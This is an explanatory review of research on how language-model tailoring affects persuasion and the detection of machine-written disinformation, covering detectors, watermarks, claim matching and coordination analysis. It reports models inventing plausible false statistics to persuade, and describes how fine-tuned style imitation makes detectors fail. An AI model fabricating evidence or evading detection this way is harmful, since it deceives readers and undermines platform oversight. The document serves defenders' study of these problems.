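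The remaining difference comes largely from sample size. A true gain of 0.43 points is compatible with both the estimate of −1.37, which has a margin of error of 2.2, and the wide interval from the GPT-4 debates. The large studies of opinion are therefore consistent with each other. They suggest that the gain from tailoring is probably above zero and below one point in 100, at least for policy arguments written by models available up to early 2025.

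### Evidence on style and on false claims

None of these experiments isolates the effect of imitating a group's style. The rephrased Facebook adverts come closest because both versions promoted the same cause, but the models could change the arguments as well as the style. In the partisan experiment, GPT-4 imitated parties' beliefs as well as their language. The instructions for the charity posts were to use a suitable tone, language and message.

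Tailoring may not have changed style much even when models were free to change it. Salvi and colleagues used LIWC to compare GPT-4's debate arguments and found that those written with personal facts had almost the same linguistic profile as those written without. If the facts helped GPT-4 persuade, they probably did so by changing which arguments it chose. Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, so it usually did not pass as a member of their own group.

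*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version covers research up to October 2025, describes another experiment, by El Baff and colleagues. Models rewrote ineffective arguments in styles meant for liberals or conservatives, and people rated the rewrites as significantly more effective than the originals. But a model can improve a poor argument without tailoring it to a group, so measuring the effect of tailoring would also require a neutral rewrite for comparison.

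An experiment would need four versions of the library's notice to separate the effect of style from that of topic. Two would be about exams and two about large-print novels, and each topic would have one version written like a group chat and one like the leaflet. If each teenager read one version, chosen at random, the difference in response to the two exam notices would be the effect of style. A fifth, plain notice would show whether either was better than no tailoring.

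Evidence on tailored *false* claims is just as thin. Most of these experiments used product adverts or policy arguments, and the writers of the charity posts were told to avoid falsehoods. Noels and colleagues describe the exception, a study by Timm and colleagues in which models in personalised debates invented plausible statistics and shifted people's positions significantly more than standard human arguments did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the models' arguments also differed in being machine-written and containing false statistics. Caffier and colleagues list the same study among those that found no benefit from personalisation, which suggests that the other two differences explain the larger shift.

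The 707-issue study gives some indirect evidence about falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so two extra claims were associated with a larger change in opinion than personalisation produced. An operator who doesn't care about accuracy can supply any number of claims. The methods that increased the number of claims also made more of them wrong, but the study doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

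## Detecting machine-written text after tailoring

A platform that can't check every claim in a post may still want to know whether a machine wrote it. One reason, given by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) in *When Detection Fails*, is that an influence operation may post only opinions that a real person could honestly hold, and deceive people about how many others hold them. Fact-checking can't expose this deception, but a detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, might.

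Detectors rely on patterns typical of machine-written text, so tailoring should make detection harder. The size of the effect depends on the method. Describing an audience in the prompt has lowered detectors' scores by only a few percentage points, while further training a model on a writer's own work has made some detectors perform worse than guessing.

### Trained classifiers and statistical detectors

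To train a classifier, developers take an existing network, often RoBERTa, show it thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine", and adjust it until it reproduces the labels. The classifier can use any cue that helps, so it tends to be very accurate on text like its training examples and much less accurate on unfamiliar subjects or text generated by newer models.

Language models produce likely tokens more often than people do, because people choose words for what they mean. A statistical detector checks for this difference by running the text through a scoring model, a language model used only to measure how probable each token was. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that generated the text, because models trained on similar writing make similar predictions.

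The simplest score is the average log-likelihood,

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where *L* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the scoring model gave to token *x*ⱼ after reading everything before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short text had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their logarithms average −1.04. With two less expected words in the middle, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.25, and the average would fall to −2.07. A score closer to zero means more predictable text, which is a sign of a machine.

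This score can fail when a subject is surprising no matter who writes about it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result looked less predictable than the average human text. A detector given the answer but not the request would wrongly attribute the text to a person. Tailored messages could easily cause the same mistake, since they often combine a story with unrelated concerns.

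Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fast-DetectGPT*, corrects for this by comparing the text with alternatives. At each position, it keeps the preceding words and draws random replacements for the next token from the scoring model's own predictions. The score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where log *p*(*x*) is the log-likelihood of the whole text, and *μ̃* and *σ̃* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods of the alternatives. If a library notice has a log-likelihood of −40 and its alternatives average −52 with a standard deviation of 4, its score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written texts typically scored about 3 and human-written ones about 0. With an odd subject, the alternatives are improbable too, so the oddity largely cancels out.

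Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models. Its score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}\log p_1(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j}\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x_{<j})\,\log p_2(v \mid x_{<j})}$$

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. The top line is how surprising the text is to model 1, which is just the average log-likelihood with its sign changed. The bottom line is how surprising model 1's *predictions* are to model 2, and it estimates how much surprise to expect from a machine writing at that point. Human text scores about 1 on average, and anything below 0.901 counts as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73.

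One can also ask a language model whether an AI or a human wrote a text. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of posts about disasters, includes a detector that does this and computes a score by comparing the probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human". If the model assigns "AI" twice the probability of "human", the score is 0.67.

### Error rates and AUROC

All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a text. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of stories by ChatGPT at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98% at a rate of 10%.

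AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two machine-written notices score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human-written ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The machine-written notice scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate human text as more likely to be machine-written than machine text. At 0.1, it does this in nine out of ten pairs of one human and one machine text. Inverting the score would then give a good detector, but a moderator looking at an unknown post cannot tell whether it is the kind of text for which the score is reversed.

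A detector can also have a high AUROC and be useless in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of all human-written texts. Hans and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the false positive rate at 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. At that rate, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in their tests.

### Text written for a group

Zugecova and colleagues also ran three detectors on their 2024 PerDisNews articles. The table gives the true positive rates for the three kinds of request.

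| Detector | No audience | Group's name | Group's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier built on Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Longformer classifier | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.833 |
| Binoculars | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Average | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.877 |

When the request included a full description of the audience, the detectors missed about 12 articles in 100 instead of nine. The best classifier missed about four in 1,000 regardless of the request.

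Nobody knows what caused the small drop. Zugecova and colleagues speculate that the classifiers saw few tailored texts in training, but that can't explain why Binoculars also got worse, because it doesn't learn from labelled examples. They also point out that the more detailed prompts were longer, which might change a model's writing regardless of the audience. Padding a prompt with an equally long paragraph about something else would test this. Refusals probably didn't cause the drop. They were slightly harder to detect than ordinary articles, but the tailored texts included fewer of them.

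These articles were an easy case for detectors because most were several hundred words of formal news prose, and the tailoring changed their topic more than their style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both do better on longer texts, where averaging the score over more tokens makes it less noisy.

PerDisNews can't be used to measure false alarms, because every article in it is machine-written. Zugecova and colleagues set the thresholds on an older collection with 1,200 machine-written articles and only 73 human-written ones. One mistake among those 73 is a false positive rate of 1.4%, so this collection can't show whether a detector's false positive rate is low enough for a large platform. Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.74 on the older collection, which suggests that its respectable true positive rate came with many false alarms.

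### Text written for a platform

Tailoring a text to a social network reduced detection more than tailoring it to a group. In the multilingual study of 16 open models, three trained detectors flagged 77% of the texts on average. Macko then removed refusals and noisy texts and scored the rest from 0 to 3 by how well they suited their platform. The true positive rate fell from 0.93 for texts that scored 0 to 0.67 for those that scored 3. For group tailoring, the rate was 0.80 for texts with none and 0.72 for well-tailored ones.

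Text length seems to explain little of why some texts were harder to detect than others. Texts for X, which have to be short, were the hardest to detect, at 0.747, but those for Telegram and Mastodon were only slightly easier, at 0.775 and 0.777. The models that wrote the shortest texts were not the hardest to detect either. The detectors identified 90% of the texts by Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 115 words, but only 56% of those by Gemma 3 27B, which were twice as long. In English, they identified only 37% of Gemma's texts.

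The drop from 0.93 to 0.67 pools all 16 models, so some of it probably reflects which model wrote the texts. Gemma 3 27B was among the best at fitting platforms, so the texts that scored 3 must include many of its posts. If the detectors do poorly on Gemma 3 for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of similar models in their training data, well-fitted text would look hard to detect even if the fit made no difference. Gemma 3 4B tailored its texts slightly better than the 27B model, and the detectors caught 68% of the 4B model's texts. Comparing well-fitted and badly fitted texts by the same model would separate the effect of fit from the effect of the model.

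Contrary to the other results, texts for European conservatives fitted their group best but were the easiest to detect, at 0.785, compared with 0.759 for urban residents and 0.754 for texts with no target group. They also contained the most noise and had the lowest language quality, which may have made them easier to detect. However, the smallest Llama models produced the most noise of any models, and the detectors caught only 63% of their texts, so noise doesn't reliably make a text detectable. Poor fit to the platform is a likelier cause, since the texts for conservatives also scored worst on that measure. The difference is only three percentage points, so it may not need much explanation.

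Detectors caught 78% of machine-written texts that supported a false story and 75% of those that opposed one. A platform that removed everything its detector flagged would therefore remove machine-written corrections at nearly the same rate as machine-written disinformation.

Macko's collection, like PerDisNews, has no tailored texts written by people, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. This is a serious gap because people also change their writing to fit a platform. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors on Russian text, argues that templates and length requirements alter a text even when nobody is trying to deceive a detector. A notice that a council press officer cuts to 280 characters might be as hard to classify as one cut by a model.

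### Text that imitates a writer

Naming a style in the prompt barely affects a good detector. When Hans and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan or like a pirate, the detector Binoculars missed at most 1% more of the texts. The pirate prompt changes the vocabulary, but the model still seems to choose its words in much the same way.

Imitation based on a writer's own work is harder to detect. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* with a two-part benchmark called StyloBench. For the literary part, they further trained three small models on the works of each of seven authors, from Plato to Mark Twain. Each model then continued real passages from their first 30 tokens. For the blog part, GPT-4o, two Claude models and Qwen2.5 72B imitated ordinary bloggers after seeing one to three of their posts in the prompt.

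The researchers compared these imitations with M4, a collection of ordinary machine-written text from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The table shows the AUROC of four of the seven statistical detectors they tried. Lastde measures how token probabilities vary along the text, and entropy is the scoring model's average uncertainty about the next token.

| Detector | Ordinary text by ChatGPT | Blogs imitated by Qwen2.5 72B | Blogs imitated by GPT-4o | Authors imitated by Qwen3 4B |
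|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Fast-DetectGPT was almost always right on ChatGPT's ordinary text but almost always wrong on Qwen3's imitations of authors. Entropy appears to improve as a detector, but only because Gao and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of machine text. Ordinary machine text has low entropy, so its scores pointed the wrong way. The imitations have higher entropy, which moved the scores in the right direction.

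Excluding entropy, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 10 of 120 tests on ordinary text (8%) and in 90 of 126 tests on imitated authors (71%). A detector that had simply stopped working would score around 0.5, so these results need a different explanation.

### The feature that flips

According to Gao and colleagues, the detectors rely on a feature that differs between machine and human text, but the difference reverses when a model imitates someone. To find this feature, the researchers ran texts through GPT-2, a small, old language model, and recorded its internal activations, which are numbers that reflect both the content and the style of a text.

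For ordinary text, let *v*_G be the list for a machine-written text minus the list for a human-written one. Let *v*_S be the same difference for imitated text. A direction *w* gives each number in the list a weight, and the projection *w*ᵀ*v* is the weighted sum, which measures how far apart machine and human text are in that direction. If the feature flips, the two projections have opposite signs, so their product is negative. The task is to find the *w* of length 1 that makes this product as negative as possible.

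The product can be written as a single expression,

$$(w^\top v_G)(w^\top v_S) = w^\top A\, w, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v_G v_S^\top + v_S v_G^\top\right)$$

Because the matrix *A* is symmetric, *w*ᵀ*Aw* is smallest when *w* is the eigenvector of *A* with the lowest eigenvalue. Gao and colleagues add up the matrices for many sets of four texts before solving for *w*, so that the answer doesn't depend on one odd passage.

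Two numbers per text are enough to see how this works. Suppose the first is a measure of variety and the second a measure of, say, punctuation. Take *v*_G = (1, 0.5) and *v*_S = (−1, 0.8). Machine text is higher than human text on the first number ordinarily, but lower when it imitates someone. On the second number it is higher both times. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

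which has eigenvalues of about −1.02 and 0.42. The eigenvector for the lower one is *w* ≈ (0.99, −0.11), so it consists almost entirely of the first number. The projections are 0.94 for ordinary text and −1.08 for imitated text. A detector that relies on the first number will be confidently wrong about imitations, whereas one that relies on the second will keep working.

In the real data, the feature that flips between ordinary text and imitations seems to be related to variety. Gao and colleagues used a neural network to represent a text's words as points in space, then estimated how many dimensions the points spread over. More dimensions mean more varied wording. In ordinary text, the estimate was 10.0 for people and 6.6 for machines, but in one set of imitations it was higher for the machine (13.1) than for the author it imitated (12.0). A detector that treats less varied wording as a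 sign of machine writing would then rate the author's text as more likely to be machine-written than the imitation.

To test whether the detectors depended on this feature or their scores only moved with it, Gao and colleagues shuffled the words of human texts into nonsense, which removes the meaning, and compared versions at opposite ends of the flipping feature. Most detectors told the two ends apart, with an average AUROC above 0.6, while the AUROC of the Entropy detector fell below 0.4. When the researchers separated the nonsense along an unrelated direction, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. This is good evidence that the feature influences the detectors.

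It is less clear that good imitation causes the flip. The human texts in the literary set come from famous books, which the scoring model had probably seen many times in training. Hans and colleagues found that this kind of exposure can make well-known texts look machine-written. The US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, and three of the 11 famous texts they tried were classified as machine-written. If the scoring model has partly memorized *Emma*, real Austen will look more predictable than any imitation. Consistent with this, Austen produced the strongest reversals, with an AUROC of 0.03 to 0.08 for Fast-DetectGPT.

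Unknown bloggers are a better test, since a scoring model is less likely to have memorised their writing. Fast-DetectGPT stayed above 0.5 for all four models that imitated bloggers, which fits the memory explanation, but Lastde scored 0.07 on GPT-4o's imitations, which does not. Memory of famous books probably exaggerates the literary results without explaining the whole effect.

The reversal was also strongest for Qwen3 4B, the smallest of the three models that imitated authors. The imitations jumped between ideas more than the authors' own writing did, by Gao and colleagues' measures. Some of these texts may have fooled detectors because they were erratic, and a human reader might well notice the erratic writing.

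### Predicting which detectors will fail

Gao and colleagues turned the shuffled texts into a test called StyloCheck, which estimates how well a detector will work on imitations before anyone collects them. The test uses one ordinary and one literary passage written by people, each shuffled into 800 versions that range from lightly disturbed to nearly backwards. The detector must then separate the 50 versions with the most of the flipping feature from the 50 with the least.

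A detector that scores well above 0.5 on this test depends on the feature and is likely to get worse on imitated text. One that scores near 0.5 does not use the feature, so its accuracy should stay about the same. A score below 0.5 suggests that the detector will improve on imitated text, as entropy did.

The study's summary reports a correlation of 85% between StyloCheck's predictions and the real changes in performance, but the detailed results are weaker. Over 100 repetitions, the correlation was above 0.7 in 78% of cases and above 0.5 in 90%. Each correlation is also based on only seven detectors. One of them (entropy) behaves in the opposite way from the rest, and a single outlier like that can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The researchers also checked the test's predictions on the same two collections they used to build it. StyloCheck looks useful as a warning, but researchers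 still need to show that it works for a new detector on a new kind of imitation, such as posts in the style of a forum.

### Trained classifiers on imitated text

Trained classifiers mostly lost their ability to tell machine-written text from human text, rather than reversing in the same way. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different collections and measured its AUROC on each kind of text.

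| Training examples | Ordinary text | Imitated authors | Imitated blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | >0.99 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Imitated authors | 0.71 | >0.99 | 0.68 |
| Both | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.72 |

After training on examples, the classifier detected imitations of authors almost perfectly, so the imitations still differ from the authors' own writing. But this training hardly helped it detect imitations of bloggers. Defenders therefore need examples of the particular kind of imitation they face, which disinformation operators have no reason to provide.

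Dawkins and colleagues studied the same problem with short posts, which are closer to what an influence operation would write. They generated 505,159 Twitter-style posts on 11 controversial topics, using two versions of GPT-4o and two small Llama models. A RoBERTa classifier trained on examples from the model that wrote the posts reached up to 99% accuracy on the standard models. It did much worse on versions that the researchers had trained further on real tweets, and detectors given no examples did worse still. Training on examples from a closely related model didn't solve the problem.

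Human readers could not reliably distinguish posts by the further-trained GPT-4o from real tweets. The 250 people tested were right 54% of the time, but they were recruited from a crowdworking site, and regular members of a forum might perform differently.

Current commercial detectors also catch imitations far more often when a model has only been prompted than when it has been trained further. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked three models from 2024 to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and samples in the prompt, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of these authors, Pangram flagged 3% of its passages and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector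 flagged any of the human-written passages in this comparison.

Readers with postgraduate degrees in creative writing compared passages from language models given further training with imitations by trained human writers. Using a statistical model, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that these readers would pick the machine's passage as closer to the author's style 74% of the time. The same readers had strongly preferred the human imitations when the language models worked from prompts alone. So further training can make text both harder to detect and more convincing, at least in literature.

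A busy forum has enough text for this kind of training, so a group's shared writing style is a more worrying target than most individuals' styles. The experiment on tweets comes closest to testing this, but its training posts came from across Twitter, where no single community's habits dominate. The newest models in any of these tests date from the first half of 2025.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer builds into the text as the model writes it, so detection doesn't rely on guessing from style. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

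Short posts also make watermarks hard to detect. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 tokens would be ones the watermark favors. A 200-token leaflet with 130 would be 4.2 standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance. A 20-token post with the same proportion, 13, would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 10, and many human-written posts would match it.

Tailoring shouldn't remove the watermark, because the tokens the model favours depend on the key, not the style. A developer can also keep a record of everything its model writes and check suspicious posts against it. But Hans and colleagues point out that both methods require full control of the model. Even where the law obliges companies to mark machine-written text, an operator who runs an open model controls it and can leave the mark out. Every text in Macko's study came from an open model.

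### How many flags are right

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, 500 of which were written by a model. Its detector has a true positive rate of 67%, the same as for the posts that suited their platform best. Its false positive rate is assumed to be 5%, because this rate can't be calculated from Macko's texts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 335 | 165 | 500 |
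| Human-written | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 810 | 9,190 | 10,000 |

Only 335 of the 810 flags are right, or 41%. Most of the people whose posts the platform flags wrote them themselves.

For a platform that has to act on flags, false alarms are a bigger problem than the missed detections caused by tailoring. Even if tailoring had no effect and the true positive rate were 0.93, the detector would catch 465 of the machine-written posts but also flag 475 human ones, so just under half of its flags would be right. If the true positive rate stayed at the lower level caused by tailoring but the false positive rate were cut to 0.5%, the detector would flag only about 48 human posts, and 88% of its flags would be right.

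Few detectors still work when they are allowed very few false positives. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas in which only one of four detectors could still detect machine text while keeping its false positive rate below 0.5%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) adds that published error rates may be too low. Researchers usually test detectors on altered machine text but unaltered human text, although people's posts also go through grammar checkers and formatting tools. When the study altered both, one change that readers can't see led detectors to flag up to 98% of human documents as machine-written.

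Detectors also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Hans and colleagues cite a study in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of English exam essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Their own detector correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for learners, so the problem is avoidable. Mikros still counts it among the main obstacles to using detectors as evidence in court.

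Text that a detector correctly flags as machine-written may not be disinformation. The town library might use a model to write its notices, and a pensioner might use one to tidy up a complaint about the opening hours.

A platform can reduce its errors by judging accounts instead of single posts. If it checked ten posts from each account and acted only when the detector flagged at least four, it would catch 98% of model-run accounts and wrongly act against about one person in 1,000, assuming the same error rates as before and independent errors. But errors are not independent when they come from the way someone writes. A person whose posts were flagged 48% of the time, the lowest rate for those exam essays, would have about a 79% chance of being wrongly acted against.

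## Finding false claims and campaigns across differently worded versions

Whether a machine wrote a post and whether the post is true are separate questions. The European Commission describes a wave of posts claiming that radical Islamists were "invading" Europe's Christmas markets. The posts included videos of peaceful demonstrations and an AI-generated photo of a heavily guarded market. A perfect detector of AI-made content would have flagged the photo but not the videos, although both were misleading.

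OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose website credited its articles to outside experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found 34 elsewhere on the internet, some by different authors. The deception in the copied academic papers was the false attribution, so a detector would probably have passed them as human writing, and a fact-checker might have found little wrong with their contents.

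Other methods look for the false claim itself, manipulative rhetoric, attempts to divert a conversation, or accounts controlled by the same operator. Tailoring interferes with some of these methods much more than with others.

### Reducing many wordings to one claim

Claim matching ignores style and authorship. A program picks out the statements that someone could check and rewrites each in a standard form. Three wordings of the library notice might come out like this:

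| Wording | Claim about the hours | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Library's open till 9 Tues + Thurs from 1 March. Free wifi, big tables. | Open until 21:00, Tuesday and Thursday, from 1 March | Free wifi; big tables |
| From 1 March the library will remain open until nine o'clock on Tuesday and Thursday evenings. The large-print novels are on the ground floor. | Open until 21:00, Tuesday and Thursday, from 1 March | Location of the large-print novels |
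| library's open til 9 tues n thurs | Open until 21:00, Tuesday and Thursday | None |

The program then searches a collection of fact-checks for claims with a similar meaning, usually by comparing embeddings. Developers train these embeddings to put sentences with the same meaning close together even when the wording differs, which is roughly the opposite of what a style embedding does. Finally, a person or a language model compares the details and decides whether the fact-check applies. In the library example, the council's timetable can serve as the fact-check.

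Most of the difficulty is in that last comparison. "Open until nine" and "open until ten" have nearly the same embedding, but only one is true. The group-chat message also leaves out the start date, so on 20 February it is wrong while the other two notices are right. The program must also recognise whether the writer is asserting the claim. Someone who posts "No, the library isn't open till ten, whatever Dave told you" repeats a false claim to correct it, and a platform that put a warning on that post would penalise the correction.

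In principle, claim matching removes much of the advantage of tailoring. An operator can produce 150 versions of a false story, but each version has to keep the central claim in order to spread it, so a single fact-check can cover them all. For example, six fact-checks should cover nearly all of PerDisNews, because its articles are versions of only six false stories.

But tailored versions also contain claims that the original story didn't. If a model adds silent study rooms for students and a free minibus for pensioners, there are two more claims to check, each appearing in only some versions. Someone also has to notice a claim before anyone can check it. Ceolin, a researcher interviewed by Computer Weekly, thinks bad AI-generated content is harder to spot when it effectively targets a specific group. He described this risk without measuring it, but it is plausible because outsiders who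 might have reported the content never see it.

Some systems match broader storylines instead of single claims. The European Journalism Observatory's *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* describes an experiment in which several language models labelled social media posts in eight languages without first seeing labelled examples. They filled in more than 20 fields for each post, including whom it targeted, what emotion it expressed and which known narrative it belonged to, such as one about the war in Ukraine.

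Matching posts by narrative helps connect those that share no specific claim. However, a narrative such as "the council neglects young people" can rest on true or false statements, so a match shows what a post is about, not whether it is accurate.

### Training a classifier to ignore style

Fake-news classifiers don't need an existing fact-check. Developers train them on articles labelled true or false, but tone is often an easy way to tell the two apart. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of true and false articles, and 80% of the false ones are sensational but only 20% of the true ones are. A classifier that labels every sensational article false and the rest true will be right 80% of the time without using the articles' claims.

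Language models can defeat this shortcut by rewriting a false story in a sober style. In the 2024 paper *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu and colleagues used language models to imitate trusted news sources, and classifiers that relied on style performed significantly worse. They also proposed a more robust classifier, trained on versions of each article in several styles, all with the same label. If every article in the example above appears in both a sober and a sensational version, judging by tone gives the right label only half the time, so the classifier has to learn something else.

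It may instead learn something other than whether a claim is true. One of MegaFake's four types of fake article keeps the style of a genuine report and changes only details such as events or quantities. If someone changed one digit in the library's closing time, catching the error would require checking the timetable, because no feature of the writing would reveal it.

MegaFake also shows how easily labels can come to depend on style. Its "sheep's clothing" type counts both false stories rewritten soberly and *true* stories rewritten sensationally as fake news. By that rule, "Night owls rejoice! Library flings open its doors till NINE!" would be fake even if the hours were correct. A classifier trained on such examples would learn to treat tabloid writing as a sign of fake news, which is the bias Wu and colleagues wanted to remove. The label is useful for research on deceptive presentation,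 but not for deciding whether a claim is false.

The collection is better designed than most in that about a quarter of its articles (41,706 of the 170,791 that each of its two models produced) are true news that a model polished or summarised. A classifier therefore can't succeed by treating all machine-written text as false.

Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on fake news written by people and tested them on fake news written by machines, and did the reverse. Performance dropped significantly in both directions. The classifiers had probably learned habits of the people or models that wrote their examples, since a classifier that had learned to recognise falsehood itself should still have worked when the writer changed. Varying the training data helps. With equal amounts of training data, classifiers trained on MegaFake did better on an outside test set than those trained on any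 of seven other collections of machine-written fake news. Adding articles improved performance substantially up to about 20,000.

All this work concerns news articles in a mainstream or tabloid style. A false story in the style of an allotment forum would differ from the training examples in vocabulary, length and punctuation. A classifier trained on two styles of each article may have learned to ignore only the differences between those two.

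### Marking rhetoric

Persuasion-technique classifiers mark passages that use devices such as loaded language, appeals to fear or personal attacks. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) cites a 2023 contest on this task that covered online news in several languages. The approach is appealing because a story that relies on fear usually still does after a model rewords it for another audience.

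But honest writers use the same persuasion techniques. "Exams are coming", in the teenagers' library notice, is a mild appeal to fear. The tailored texts in AI-TRAITS contained more of these techniques than the untailored ones, but the same might well be true of a charity's fundraising letters. Labels can show readers which persuasion techniques a text uses, but they are poor grounds for removing it.

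People also disagree about which rhetorical features a message contains. For *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025), Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts had three researchers label 200 pairs of YouTube messages for features such as irony, hyperbole, loaded questions and personal attacks. The three agreed 88% of the time on average on the features the study kept. But on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, only 14 of the features scored above 0.4, a common threshold for good agreement.

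### Comments that change the subject

Krykoniuk and colleagues mainly wanted to recognise replies that take a conversation off topic, rather than to study rhetoric. Disinformation campaigns sometimes use such replies to start political arguments, and comment sections are a natural place for them. CJI, a Moldovan journalism centre, monitored comments on 57 YouTube channels over six weeks. Its *Amplification of potential disinformation narratives in YouTube comments* (2026) concluded that comments actively help such narratives to spread.

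The researchers took 1,684 pairs of messages from the comments on 50 BBC News videos from 2023. Each pair was either a message and its reply or a video's title and a comment on the video. A person rated how far the second message departed from the first, from 1 (fully on topic) to 5 (fully derailed). Suppose someone comments that the library now stays open until nine on Tuesdays. The reply "Good, I can go after work" would score 1. "'Library' comes from the Latin word for book" would score about 4, because the conversation could still recover, and "My train was late again" would score 5.

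They also describe each message as a point with three coordinates, for how well it connects to the conversation (*x*), how much attitude it expresses (*y*) and how poor its logic is (*z*). The size of the jump from message *i* to message *j* is the ordinary distance between the points,

$$d = \sqrt{(x_j - x_i)^2 + (y_j - y_i)^2 + (z_j - z_i)^2}$$

If a comment is at (3, 1, 0) and the reply is at (1, 2, 2), the distance between them is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A reply at (3, 2, 0), which only adds some feeling, is 1 away. Derailment can appear as a long jump, a sharp change of direction or a landing in a region where bad-faith tactics are common. When the researchers mapped the real messages by the features they contained, the derailing ones gathered in one part of the map.

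*AI is making disinformation harder to spot* (Roberts and Krykoniuk, August 2026), an article for general readers, describes an automatic version. A language model generates several reasonable replies to a genuine comment. The system then compares the actual reply with these, and a large difference suggests that someone is changing the subject. In the article's example, a commenter jokes that Volodymyr Zelensky must wonder how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through. The model generated replies such as "One too many?", whereas the real reply attacked Zelensky for banning his opposition.

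News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026), a version of the same article, reports that 65% of the derailing messages contained a leap in logic, 36% a red herring and 20% a personal attack. It also reports that the system correctly identified derailing comments about 77% of the time, which is about as often as human researchers agree with each other. The system did roughly twice as well as those based on the sentiment of individual words.

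That is a good result for a hard task, but the system detects derailing comments, not disinformation. The researchers labelled what the comments did without knowing who had written them or why, so nobody can say how many came from an organised campaign and how many from people wandering off topic, as they often do. Roberts and Krykoniuk accept this and propose the system as an early warning for human moderators. Its usefulness would depend on how many innocent digressions it flags, which can't be determined from the 77% figure. The five-point scale also doesn't distinguish a comment about a late train from a divisive political attack.

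The method's clear advantage for tailored text is that changing a message's punctuation or slang shouldn't hide a change of subject. Clumsy tailoring might even make a message easier to catch by introducing a leap in logic, as in a notice that links the library's hours to students' views on the climate.

The system's errors could also favour machine-written comments. It treats a language model's replies as the standard for normal conversation, so a relevant reply generated by an operator's model may come closer to that standard than a human's. A forum's regulars also often make references that outsiders can't follow. Krykoniuk and colleagues give the example of a comment about "manbearpig" under a video about Al Gore, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know the *South Park* episode it refers to. They expected automatic systems to struggle with such links, and a detector that does could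 flag a real member's in-joke and pass an outsider's bland reply.

### Accounts that act together

Account-level methods can do without the text altogether. As the European Commission puts it, knowing who amplifies disinformation and whether a campaign is coordinated is just as important as following the content. A simple test is to compare the links that two accounts share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of links, their overlap is

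$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

the number of links both accounts have shared divided by the number that either has. Two accounts that have each posted 20 links, 15 of them the same, have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.60. Two ordinary members of a forum with two links in common have an overlap of 2/38, or about 0.05. Investigators can make the test stricter by counting only links that both accounts posted within a few minutes of each other.

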